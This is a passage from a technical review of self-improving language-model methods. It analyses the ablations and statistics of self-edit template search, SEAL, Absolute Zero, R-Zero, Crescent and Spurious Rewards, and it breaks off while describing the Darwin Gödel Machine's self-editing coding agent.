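In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University let the model write the template and choose the training settings, and kept only the update rule fixed. The model's best template reached 45.1%, while SEAL's human-written "rewrite" template scored 50.3% without any outer-loop training. This suggests that human wording was not limiting SEAL's score.

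### What the model could change

A template in this experiment consists of an instruction for turning a passage into training text and a list of six settings. The settings are the adapter's rank and scale, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the number of examples averaged before each weight update, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. The model writes the template before it sees any passage. It then reads a passage and follows its own instruction to produce a list of strings. A copy of the model trains on the strings and takes the test, as in SEAL.

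Cheong and colleagues used SEAL's 50 training passages and 200 test passages, but replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B, a newer model trained to reason before it answers. Earlier Qwen models often failed to write a usable template, so letting the model design the template required a more capable model.

They compared four conditions. Two used a fixed template, "implications" in one and "rewrite" in the other, and the model wrote 15 self-edits per passage. In the other two, the learned-template conditions, the model wrote five templates per iteration and filled in each one three times for every passage. With 50 passages, each condition tested 750 self-edits per iteration. The model wrote its templates from a general prompt, which in the archive condition also included the two best and two worst earlier templates with their scores.

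After each iteration, the outer loop picked the two best templates for each passage from those that had raised the score, along with the best set of strings from each template. It fine-tuned the model on both, which trained it to design templates and fill them in. The table gives accuracy on the 200 test passages, with 95% intervals. Iteration 0 is Qwen3-8B before any outer-loop training.

| Iteration | Implications | Rewrite | No archive | With archive |
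|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 ± 2.9% | 50.3 ± 3.1% | 26.3 ± 3.2% | 4.4 ± 1.4% |
| 1 | 26.3 ± 2.9% | 46.9 ± 3.2% | 27.9 ± 3.3% | 39.5 ± 3.3% |
| 2 | 23.9 ± 3.1% | 45.6 ± 3.1% | 27.9 ± 3.2% | 45.1 ± 3.2% |
| 3 | 27.9 ± 3.0% | 43.6 ± 3.0% | 28.1 ± 3.2% | 37.7 ± 3.0% |
| 4 | 27.4 ± 2.9% | 40.7 ± 3.2% | 28.7 ± 3.3% | 36.5 ± 3.2% |

The intervals come from the spread between passages, so they account for questions that share a passage but not for luck in which template the model wrote. Each score in the last two columns depends on a single template, which the model wrote once and used on all 200 passages. The 45.1% is also the best of five such scores, picked after the fact, which biases it slightly upward. It roughly matched the human template, "rewrite", only because "rewrite" had fallen to 45.6% by that iteration.

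The two fixed templates fill the same two-by-two grid as in SEAL, with very different results:

| Effect, in percentage points | SEAL, two rounds | Qwen3-8B, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under "implications" | +7.3 | +7.1 |
| Training, under "rewrite" | +6.2 | −9.6 |
| Better template, before training | +9.7 | +30.0 |
| Better template, after training | +8.6 | +13.3 |
| Interaction | −1.1 | −16.7 |

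The new interaction has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is real for these two runs. The trained model with the stronger template scored 20.4 points higher than the untrained model with the weaker one. Training's share of that gain, measured by Shapley value, is −1.3 points, so on these figures human wording produced the whole gain.

### A broken learning rate and a partial recovery

The run with an archive began at 4.4%, almost certainly worse than leaving the model alone. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and updates that are too large destroy what the model already knew. The template that scored 4.4% used a rate of 0.0015 for 15 passes, while SEAL used 0.001 for ten. Two of the five templates on the training passages used 0.005, the top of the range that Cheong and colleagues called typical in the prompt. Average accuracy on the training passages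 was 18.5%. If those two templates scored close to zero, the other three averaged about 31%.

One iteration later, the test score had recovered to 39.5%. Cheong and colleagues credit the archive, because the two broken templates had scored badly enough to take the bottom two places, and the next prompt showed them to the model as failures to avoid. That is plausible, but the outer loop also discouraged such templates, since it trained the model only on templates that had raised the score, which a template that wrecks the copy never does. A fixed-improver control, in which the original Qwen3-8B writes every template and only the archive changes between iterations, would separate the two effects. The paper has no such run, so the recovery could be due to the archive, the training or both.

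Cheong and colleagues attribute the decline after iteration 2 to drift, as the model trains repeatedly on its own increasingly similar output. But some of the 8.6-point drop may come from a difference in one setting of the test templates. The templates at iterations 2 and 4 contain the same instruction, but the first averages two strings per weight update and the second uses one, which doubles the number of updates. On the training passages, where five templates contribute to each score, accuracy fell only from 40.1% to 36.3%, which is within the margin of error.

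### Human design in the best learned template

Cheong and colleagues started the archive with four templates from SEAL, with "rewrite" and the "long" version of "implications" at the top. No template the model wrote displaced either of them. By the end, the model's templates called for paraphrases of the passage in several formats, such as bullet points, questions and answers, or a table, followed by a list of implications. This roughly combines the top two templates, but it scored lower than "rewrite" alone, which was the first example the model saw.

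The learned settings stayed close to SEAL's as well:

| Setting | SEAL templates in the archive | Learned template, iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank | 32 | 64 |
| Adapter scale | 64 | 128 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 10 |
| Strings per update | 1 | 1 |

The rank and scale both doubled, so their ratio, and therefore the adapter's strength, did not change. The prompt discouraged a wider search over hyperparameters, because it encouraged the model to be creative with the instruction but to "follow largely similar hyperparameters" to the best templates.

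The top two places were also harder to win than they should have been. The scores for SEAL's templates came from SEAL's published result files, so they were measured with a different base model, a different judge and training data that included the passage. This made little difference for "rewrite", which scored 49.6% on the training passages in the new setup. But plain "implications" fell from 39.7% in SEAL to 20.3% here. If the "long" version fell by a similar amount, its listed score of 49.3% was far too high, and an accurate score might have let a new template into the top two. The archive stopped changing after the first iteration. Re-scoring the four seeds at the start would have taken little compute.

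The lowest entries in the archive were an instruction to repeat the passage verbatim and an empty instruction. The empty one represents a test in SEAL's revised paper in which the model saw a passage with no instruction and could write anything. After training on what it wrote, the model answered 13.8% of the questions, less than half its score without the update. This is the clearest measurement of the effect of a missing template, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can choose a format, because the model hadn't been told what the text was for.

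With an archive, the model scored 17.2 points higher at iteration 2 and 7.8 points higher at iteration 4 than without one. This gap between the two learned conditions is hard to interpret because the archive supplied a memory of past attempts, two strong human templates and a set of working hyperparameters all at once. Testing an archive that started empty would show what the memory adds.

The human-written prompt handicapped the run without an archive. It told the model to avoid relying on standard methods such as summarising and to "prefer high risk, high reward instructions", so the model settled on metaphors (such as photosynthesis as a factory), conditional statements and paradoxes. Metaphors tend to leave out the short facts needed to answer SQuAD questions, which Cheong and colleagues offer as the reason the score barely moved.

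Its training settings may matter just as much. The last test template used five passes and averaged eight strings per update. A passage with ten strings would get about six weight updates, compared with 100 under SEAL's settings, and the learning rate was less than a third of SEAL's. The copies may hardly have changed, in which case scores of 26% to 29% would mostly reflect what Qwen3-8B already knew. The model's score without an update would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

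### Loss of diversity

Cheong and colleagues measured how alike the five templates in each iteration were. They converted each instruction into a vector e with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and scored each pair as

s = (1 + cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / 2,

then averaged over the ten pairs. Identical instructions score 1, while vectors at right angles score 0.5, so differences near the top of the scale are larger than they look. A second score compares the training settings in a similar way.

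Without an archive, text similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.93 over the run, and settings similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.98. With an archive, text similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and all five templates had identical settings from iteration 3 onwards. At least three of the last five instructions were exact duplicates.

The selection step explains most of this. The outer loop gets up to 100 examples of good template writing, two winners from each of 50 passages, but these come from only five different templates. Each template appears 20 times on average, and one that is slightly better than the rest appears far more often. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce that template. Cheong and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping two winners instead of one and by sampling two of the five templates at a high temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, but these measures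 weren't enough. The archive made the problem worse because, once its contents stopped changing, it supplied the model with the same two good examples every time.

They suggest rewarding novelty explicitly, for example by keeping the best template of each distinct kind instead of the best two overall. This might work, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a distinct kind.

### Leaving out the passage

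SEAL trains the model on the original passage as well as the model's notes on it. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out in all four conditions because they wanted to measure the value of text the model controls. A copy of the model that also trained on the passage might improve just from repeated exposure to it.

In SEAL, training on the passage alone hardly helped, but the passage could still help when combined with notes. A list of implications may include the fact that one building is older than another but omit both dates, which the passage supplies. A rewrite already contains most of the facts, so the original adds less to it. The untrained scores fit this explanation. Without the passage, "implications" scored 19.4 points lower than in SEAL, while "rewrite" scored 0.9 higher.

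This is only a hint, because the comparison is across two models. If it holds up, part of the 6.2 points that SEAL gained from untrained "implications" notes came from combining the notes with the passage, so the headline score depends on a human decision to include the passage. The outer loop's gain seems to depend less on that decision, since training improved "implications" by about 7 points both with and without the passage.

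Cheong and colleagues also recorded the length of the self-edits, which bears on whether SEAL's model simply learned to write more. Under the "implications" template, the average test self-edit grew from 2,263 to 3,200 characters as accuracy rose. Under "rewrite", it shrank from 2,478 to 1,827 as accuracy fell. Within each template, the outer loop seems to have moved length and accuracy in the same direction. But length doesn't explain the difference between templates, since the shortest rewrites still beat the longest lists of implications by a wide margin.

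Cheong and colleagues propose that selection favours shorter rewrites because every extra paraphrase is another chance to alter a fact by accident, so the model gradually learns to leave things out. But accuracy also fell on the training passages, from 49.6% to 43.3%, even though the loop selected rewrites for accuracy on those same passages. Over-fitting can't explain that drop, which suggests that the fine-tuning step itself did harm. Training on randomly chosen rewrites instead of the best ones would test this. If accuracy fell just as far, the selection of rewrites would not be the cause.

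### Why "rewrite" improved in one study and declined in the other

The new experiment differs from SEAL in too many ways for the decline of "rewrite" to count as a failed replication:

| | SEAL | Qwen3-8B experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, base model | Qwen3-8B, after extensive further training |
| Passage in the training data | Yes | No |
| Settings for training the copies | Tuned for this model | Carried over from SEAL |
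| Self-edits kept per passage | 1 of 5 | 2 of 15 |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with a shorter prompt |

The judge is the least likely cause of the downward trend. A stricter judge would lower every score, but the same judge graded all five iterations, so it could produce the trend only if the style of the answers changed. The model and its settings are more likely causes. Reinforcement learning had already shaped Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own output may damage that behaviour, whereas a base model would benefit. SEAL's learning rate may also be too high for Qwen3-8B, since a rate only 50% higher, with more passes, contributed to the 4.4% result. If Qwen3-8B can answer about a third of the questions unaided, as Qwen2.5-7B could, then "implications" made it worse in every iteration.

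A clean replication would start from Qwen2.5-7B and keep everything else that Zweiger and colleagues fixed: the passages, the judge, an adapter rank of 32 and scale of 64, a learning rate of 0.001, ten passes and single-string updates. The outer loop would select self-edits as SEAL's did and fine-tune on the winners at a learning rate of 0.0003. Once "rewrite" again reached the mid-fifties, the team would remove only the passage. Running two templates with and without the passage, three times each, would take 12 runs. At about 12 hours per run on two H100 processors, the training would take six days. It would make sense to change the model, and retune its settings, only after these runs.

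### Follow-ups that fix or change other parts

The most damaging comparison for SEAL's outer loop is with *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, 2026), which has no outer loop. *SPA* used SEAL's 200-passage test and its model, Qwen2.5-7B, but had the untrained model rewrite each passage many times with seven fixed prompts. People wrote the prompts using ideas from educational psychology. One prompt is for a mind map, and another is for a discussion between two readers.

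Tang and colleagues went from SEAL's five samples per passage up to 3,200, for a total of about 120 million tokens, and gave every method the same number of tokens:

| Source of the training text | Accuracy at 120 million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| One "rephrase" prompt | 86.9% |
| One question-and-answer prompt | 89.6% |
| Active Reading (strategies written by the model) | 90.3% |
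| SPA (seven human prompts) | 91.3% |

The same model scores 91.4% when the passage is in its context, so there was little left to gain. SEAL was ahead with small amounts of data, but its advantage disappeared once the methods had a few dozen samples per passage.

Tang and colleagues also tested each of their prompts alone, and one of them asks for implications, like the template SEAL was trained from. That prompt reached 85.5% with 22 million tokens and no outer loop, 11.3 points more than SEAL reached with over five times as much text. The newer prompt differs in telling the model to keep strictly to the passage, but the comparison is still close to an ablation of the outer loop at scale. Training appears to have made the model a worse source of data.

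The likely reason is that SEAL's text is repetitive. Tang and colleagues compressed samples of each method's text, since repetitive text shrinks more. SEAL's shrank by a factor of 19.2 and SPA's by 4.4. Fine-tuning on winning self-edits had made the model's writing less varied, just as it did with the templates in the Qwen3-8B experiment. SEAL's reward scores one self-edit at a time, so the model isn't rewarded for making a second one different from the first. People chose that reward, and one that scored a whole batch of self-edits together might avoid the problem. The matched token count also leaves out the compute used by SEAL's outer loop, so SEAL's early lead took more compute than the comparison suggests.

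Active Reading resembles the learned-template conditions, except that the writer is not trained. The model proposes study strategies for a particular document, then applies them. On SQuAD it scored within a point of the human prompts, a gap too small to tell them apart with 974 questions. On QuALITY, where passages are about 5,000 tokens long, it scored 51.8% and the human prompts scored 57.0%. For five of those documents, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each strategy. The human prompts had the higher average on all five. Some of the model's own strategies did well, but many barely helped or did worse than no training. A model that can't tell which of its strategies are good needs some way to filter them, but Active Reading, as tested there, had no access to the questions and so couldn't use them for this.

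Other projects have changed what happens after the model has written its notes. *STABLE*, a public code project built on SEAL's code, aims to reduce the forgetting that occurs when one update follows another. Before merging each new adapter into the weights, it checks the adapter against limits on how many earlier answers the model may lose and how far its output probabilities may shift. These limits add more human-designed structure to handle forgetting, which SEAL's reward did not account for.

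*SE-Bench* (2026) varies the update rule, which Cheong and colleagues had kept fixed. The base model wrote its own questions and test cases from a programming interface's documentation, with the aim of storing that knowledge in its weights. Absolute Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to problems the model sets itself, failed to do this. Supervised fine-tuning on similar self-written material succeeded, though not as well as fine-tuning on curated problems. The model could write useful training material in both cases, but it learned from that material under only one of the two update rules.

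## Models that write their own practice problems

Absolute Zero, which failed to store facts in *SE-Bench*, aims to improve reasoning rather than memory. It belongs to a family of systems in which a language model proposes problems in one role and solves them in another, and reinforcement learning may train both roles. The starting point for these systems was *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer, although people still supplied the questions.

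The newer systems also write the questions they train on. The solver, which answers the questions, learns by ordinary reinforcement learning under a fixed update rule. Self-modification is learned only when feedback also trains the proposer, which writes the questions, much as SEAL's reward trains the model that writes self-edits. The most informative control therefore keeps the proposer fixed and trains only the solver on its questions.

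### Absolute Zero Reasoner: Python checks the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles on short Python programs. Every problem comes from a triplet (p, i, o) of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. If p adds up the squares of a list and i is [1, 2, 3], then o is 14. Each of the three task types hides a different part:

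- Deduction gives the program and the input and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives the program and the output and asks for an input. Any input that produces 14 counts as correct, including [3, 2, 1].
- Induction gives some input–output pairs and a short description and asks for the program, which must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen.

Each training step runs as follows:

1. The proposer's prompt names a task type, shows several earlier problems and asks for a different one. For induction, the prompt supplies an existing program, and the model writes new inputs and a description.
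2. Python runs the program. The system discards programs that crash, use a forbidden package or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, the output that Python computes becomes the answer key.
3. The model attempts each problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. One joint update trains the model on its rewards in both roles.

If s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

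r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

A problem the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75. Zhao and colleagues say they want problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to a problem the model solves only once. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. In either role, a well-formatted response that fails receives −0.5, and one with formatting errors receives −1.

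The "zero" in the name means zero human-written training problems. The run starts from a single triplet whose program returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the base model could start without it.

Absolute Zero Reasoner's training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over code and maths benchmarks from 39.8 to 46.8, and the average of a version specialised for code from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, which started from plain Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, averaged 48.6. Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 1.8 points higher than that when it started from the code version, but 1.8 points lower when it started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead therefore depends on the choice of base model, though even the lower score is close for a system trained without curated problems.

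### R-Zero: a vote replaces Python

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use a code executor. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn.

During the Challenger's turn, the frozen Solver answers each new question ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key, and p̂ is the fraction of the ten answers that agree with it. The Challenger's reward is

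r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − λ|C|/B).

The middle term rewards disagreement. Before the penalty, a question scores 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The last term penalizes repetition. The system groups questions that share many word sequences, and each question loses points in proportion to the size of its group, |C|, relative to the batch, B. With λ set to 1, as in the experiments, a question whose group makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. A question without the required opening and closing tags scores 0.

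The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps the questions whose most common answer appears three to seven times, and trains the Solver to give that answer.

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a bound from earlier work. The gap between the current Solver and the best possible one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β is a regularisation constant. This bound is largest at p̂ = ½. But when a vote sets the reward, the "best possible" Solver always gives the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. An ambiguous question that splits the Solver evenly between two readings also earns the maximum reward.

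The answer keys did get worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 filtered questions from each round and treated its answers as correct. The vote agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also became harder, with the first-round Solver's accuracy falling from 59% on first-round questions to 47% on third-round ones. Absolute Zero Reasoner avoids this trade-off because Python computes a correct output however hard the program is to follow, but every problem has to be about code.

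### Crescent: a fixed pipeline without seed data

Crescent does not train the model to write questions. In the title of *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model can improve "without external scaffolding", by which they mean seed problems and help from other models. Crescent uses a fixed "bait" prompt to get the model to produce maths questions. It discards questions that are too similar to others and takes a majority vote over the model's own answers to set the answer key. The model then trains on the resulting question-answer pairs.

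Sun and colleagues report that Crescent improves mathematical reasoning while preserving general performance, and that the pairs teach weaker models more effectively than data made by expanding a seed set. So a model can gain from its own questions with no outside data, but it still relies on human-designed structure. People wrote the bait prompt, the similarity rule and the voting rule, and the method doesn't use feedback to improve the questions.

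| Part | Absolute Zero Reasoner | R-Zero | Crescent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Python programs, three task types | Maths questions | Maths questions |
| Starting data | One trivial program | None | None |
| Answer key | Python's output | Majority of ten answers | Majority vote |
| Filter | Must run, be safe and give the same output twice | 3 to 7 of 10 answers agree | Removes near-duplicates |
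| Source of variety | Earlier problems in the prompt | Penalty for similar wording | The same removal of near-duplicates |
| Training for the proposer | Reward 1 − s | Reward for disagreement, minus the penalty | None |

All of these systems also rely on human-designed prompts. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), which describes a similar proposer–solver system, lists prompt design as a remaining source of hand-engineering. It also warns that models without external grounding can reinforce their own errors, which fits the declining accuracy of R-Zero's answer keys.

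### Removing the learned proposer and the human rules

Zhao and colleagues ran their ablations on plain Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Code | Maths | Overall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | – |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 1.4 |
| No earlier problems in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 3.0 |
| No induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 3.0 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 3.5 |
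| Base model, no training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 7.0 |

Training only the solver delivers 5.6 of the 7.0 points, or 80%, and training the proposer adds the other 1.4. Each human rule in the table contributed at least twice as much as training the proposer. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that proposer training "may not be the most critical factor for now", and suggest that learning two roles at once may cause interference.

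The 1.4-point difference could also be due to chance. Five more correct answers on AIME, which has two sets of 30 problems in this test, would erase it. If each benchmark question is treated as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two of these averages is roughly 3.5 points, or 2.5 if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5. The losses from removing the rules exceed only the smaller margin.

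Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The proposer and solver share one set of weights, so training the solver also changes the proposer, even when the proposer earns no reward. The "not trained" row therefore doesn't test a frozen proposer, which might have done worse. The full system also trains on 64 problems per role and task type at each step, so removing two task types removed two-thirds of the practice, unless the remaining type was given more problems. Part of the 3.5-point loss may come from less training rather than less variety.

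R-Zero's two models have separate weights, so its baseline is stricter. An untrained Challenger writes the questions and only the Solver learns. The fair comparison is with R-Zero after one round, which is also the one that Huang and colleagues make. These are average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

| Base model | No training | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero, one round | R-Zero, three rounds | Trained Challenger's share after one round |
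|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 36% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 22% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 59% |

The trained Challenger helped in all four cases, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But only the 3.7-point difference for Qwen3-4B is clearly larger than the likely margin of error. The OctoThinker shares are unreliable because they divide one small number by another. Later rounds raised the maths scores further, but no run used an untrained Challenger to supply questions for three rounds, so those gains could come from giving the Solver more practice.

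Huang and colleagues ran their other ablations on Qwen3-4B, the model for which the Challenger's training helped most:

| Part removed | Loss in maths | Loss in general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's training | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Repetition penalty | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Difficulty filter | 0.7 | 5.4 |

In the paper's ablation table, the full system's maths score matches R-Zero's score after one round, but its general score matches R-Zero's score after two. The figures above use the one-round scores for both, so each general loss is 0.7 points smaller than in the paper.

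Removing the learned proposer lowers maths scores more than removing either human rule, but on general reasoning, removing the filter lowers scores most. There, a trained Challenger without the filter scored 2.1 points below an untrained Challenger with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter removes badly posed questions as well as ones of the wrong difficulty, since low agreement often means that the question or its answer key is faulty.

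Part of the maths gain attributed to the learned proposer also depends on a human rule, the repetition penalty. Training the Challenger without the penalty gave a score of 45.8, only 1.4 points above the untrained Challenger. When Huang and colleagues added the penalty, the score rose another 2.3 points, bringing the total gain to 3.7. Those 2.3 points depend on both the penalty and the training, because the penalty acts only through the Challenger's reward, so switching off training switches off the penalty too.

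The penalty also measures variety crudely. It compares wording within one batch, so two questions that use the same method can count as different if their stories differ. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), a follow-up to R-Zero, describes the result as "surface-level diversity". A better penalty might make training the Challenger more valuable, but a person would have designed that too.

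None of these ablations removes the rule that decides whether an answer is right, which is the most important piece of human design. Without Python or the vote, neither system would have an answer key to train the solver on.

### Freezing the proposer and changing its reward

*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) tests whether training the proposer matters for agents that answer questions with a search engine. When the proposer was frozen, the solver gained little and got worse on some benchmarks whose questions require several connected searches. The paper's explanation is that a fixed proposer can't keep producing good multi-step questions at the right difficulty as the solver improves. A small base model that followed instructions poorly made a particularly bad frozen proposer.

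This is better evidence for the learned proposer than Absolute Zero Reasoner provides, and the type of task may explain the difference. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B can already write a valid Python program, and running the program gives the answer. A question that takes several searches must connect facts from different documents and still have one answer, so a weak proposer can fail in more ways. Training may partly teach the proposer to produce usable questions. SEAL's self-QA template similarly started worst and gained most from training. Testing a frozen proposer that had first learned the format, for example by fine-tuning on a few hundred valid questions, would separate that skill from the ability to track the solver's progress.

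*Survive or Collapse* (2026) usefully separates the reward in these systems from a "data gate", a rule F that returns 1 if a problem may enter the training pool and 0 if not. The reward influences which problems the proposer writes next, while the gate controls which ones the solver sees now. R-Zero applies almost the same preference for medium difficulty in the Challenger's reward and in the filter. This overlap may explain why removing the filter reduced maths performance so little, since the Challenger had already been trained to write problems of medium difficulty, but it doesn't explain the large loss on general reasoning. Running an untrained Challenger without the filter would complete a two-by-two comparison of Challenger training and filtering, and so measure their interaction.

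Difficulty is also only a proxy for usefulness. A problem can be hard because it requires a long calculation, and practising it may not help the solver with other problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) treats the reward 1 − s as the common choice and replaces it with one based on the direction in which a task changes the solver. This reward is closer to SEAL's and gives the proposer a better target, but people still choose which changes count as progress.

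### Gains from random rewards

The ablations so far rest on the assumption that the solver improves because its reward carries information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training models on ordinary maths problems with uninformative or wrong rewards. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
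|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random reward) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Majority-vote rewards, which R-Zero also uses to train its Solver, produced a gain of 27.1 points, 5.7 more than random rewards. Without the random-reward run, all 27.1 points would have looked like evidence that a model can teach itself from its own votes.

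The effect of spurious rewards depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards that worked on Qwen models did not work on Llama 3 or OLMo2, two other families of open models. OLMo2-7B gained only from correct rewards. The result of a random-reward control on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the gains to the update rule. GRPO, the algorithm used in these experiments and in R-Zero, compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. Its clipping rule stops rewarding a change once a token's probability is more than a set fraction, often 20%, above or below its old value. A token that starts at 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can fall to the lower limit of 72%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping restrains only the downward pushes, so on average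 the model does more of what it already tended to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in code without running it, which is correlated with better answers. The update rule, which is human-designed structure, can therefore bring out an ability from pre-training even when the reward contains no information.

Some of the gain may not require training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including one by this team. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. If a better prompt raises the starting score, the measured gain shrinks for both correct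 and random rewards. The two rewards would still produce surprisingly similar results, so the criticism weakens the claim that either taught the model much, but not the case for using random rewards as a control.

Other replies disagree about why Qwen responds this way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to data contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen test problems during pre-training and the update helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to a memorised shortcut. However, its tests treat any question that goes from wrong to right after training as leaked. The model could have got some of those questions right by adopting a better format or method, so the choice of questions partly assumes the conclusion.

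*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are. It finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy and doesn't extract information from the reward. Its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so its authors believe their training data is uncontaminated, but this does not rule out leaked test problems. Entropy and memorisation are compatible explanations, because a model with less spread-out choices would also give a memorised answer more consistently.

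Part of the solver's gain in Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero might have appeared with any reward. Both systems show their largest gains on Qwen models. Absolute Zero Reasoner added 7.0 points to Qwen2.5-7B but 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and three rounds of R-Zero added 5.5 to 6.5 points to the Qwen3 models but only 2.1 to 2.7 to the OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama. This pattern could arise because training elicits abilities the Qwen models already have, or because the other base models are weaker and learn less from any method. A standard method with human-curated maths problems also added only 4.5 points to Llama-3.1-8B. The gains outside the Qwen family are small, but they suggest that training on self-written problems contributes to the improvement.

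The direct test, which neither paper's ablation table includes, is to keep the self-written problems but give the solver random rewards. For Absolute Zero Reasoner, this would show how much of the 5.6-point gain from training the solver alone depends on Python's verdicts. A second run could give the proposer random rewards while the solver keeps its real ones. If that matched the full system, the proposer would have learned nothing useful from the difficulty reward, and the 1.4 points from training it would be a side effect of extra updates. Both runs should use a Llama or OLMo model as well as Qwen, with the best available prompt for the untrained baseline.

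## Coding agents that edit their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and SelfSearch

The systems covered so far improve by changing a model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the weights frozen and rewrites the agent scaffold around them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent and ran 80 rounds in which agents edited their own source code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so DGM tests each new version on coding tasks instead.

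The same agent solves the tasks and edits its own code, so an agent that becomes better at programming might also become better at improving itself. That assumption makes sense only when the task is programming, and in other fields DGM achieves little without manual changes.

### One round of DGM

The first agent consists of a language model, a shell for running commands, and a file editor that can only show a whole file or overwrite it. Each round has five steps:

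1. A selection rule draws a parent from the archive, which holds every earlier version that still works.
2. A separate OpenAI reasoning model, o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed, along with the official tests for that task. It writes a proposal for one general improvement, in the form of a software issue.
3. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. The evaluation code tests the new version on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
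5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection rule favours agents with high scores and few children. For agent i, with success rate αᵢ and nᵢ working children, the weight and the probability of selection are

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ) and pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 for one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked. Only an agent with a perfect score has zero probability of being picked.

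The agent cannot edit this rule, the archive, the tests, the weights of its own model, or step 2, in which o1 decides what to change. The human-written prompt for that step gives design advice, for example that tools should work on any repository and that the agent's code should not force it to use a particular tool. The Polyglot version also forbids two specific settings in tool definitions, apparently because of failed trial runs. On SWE-bench, people also supplied some of the goals. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes how DGM sometimes replaces the failed task with a ready-made goal, such as reducing the number of empty answers.

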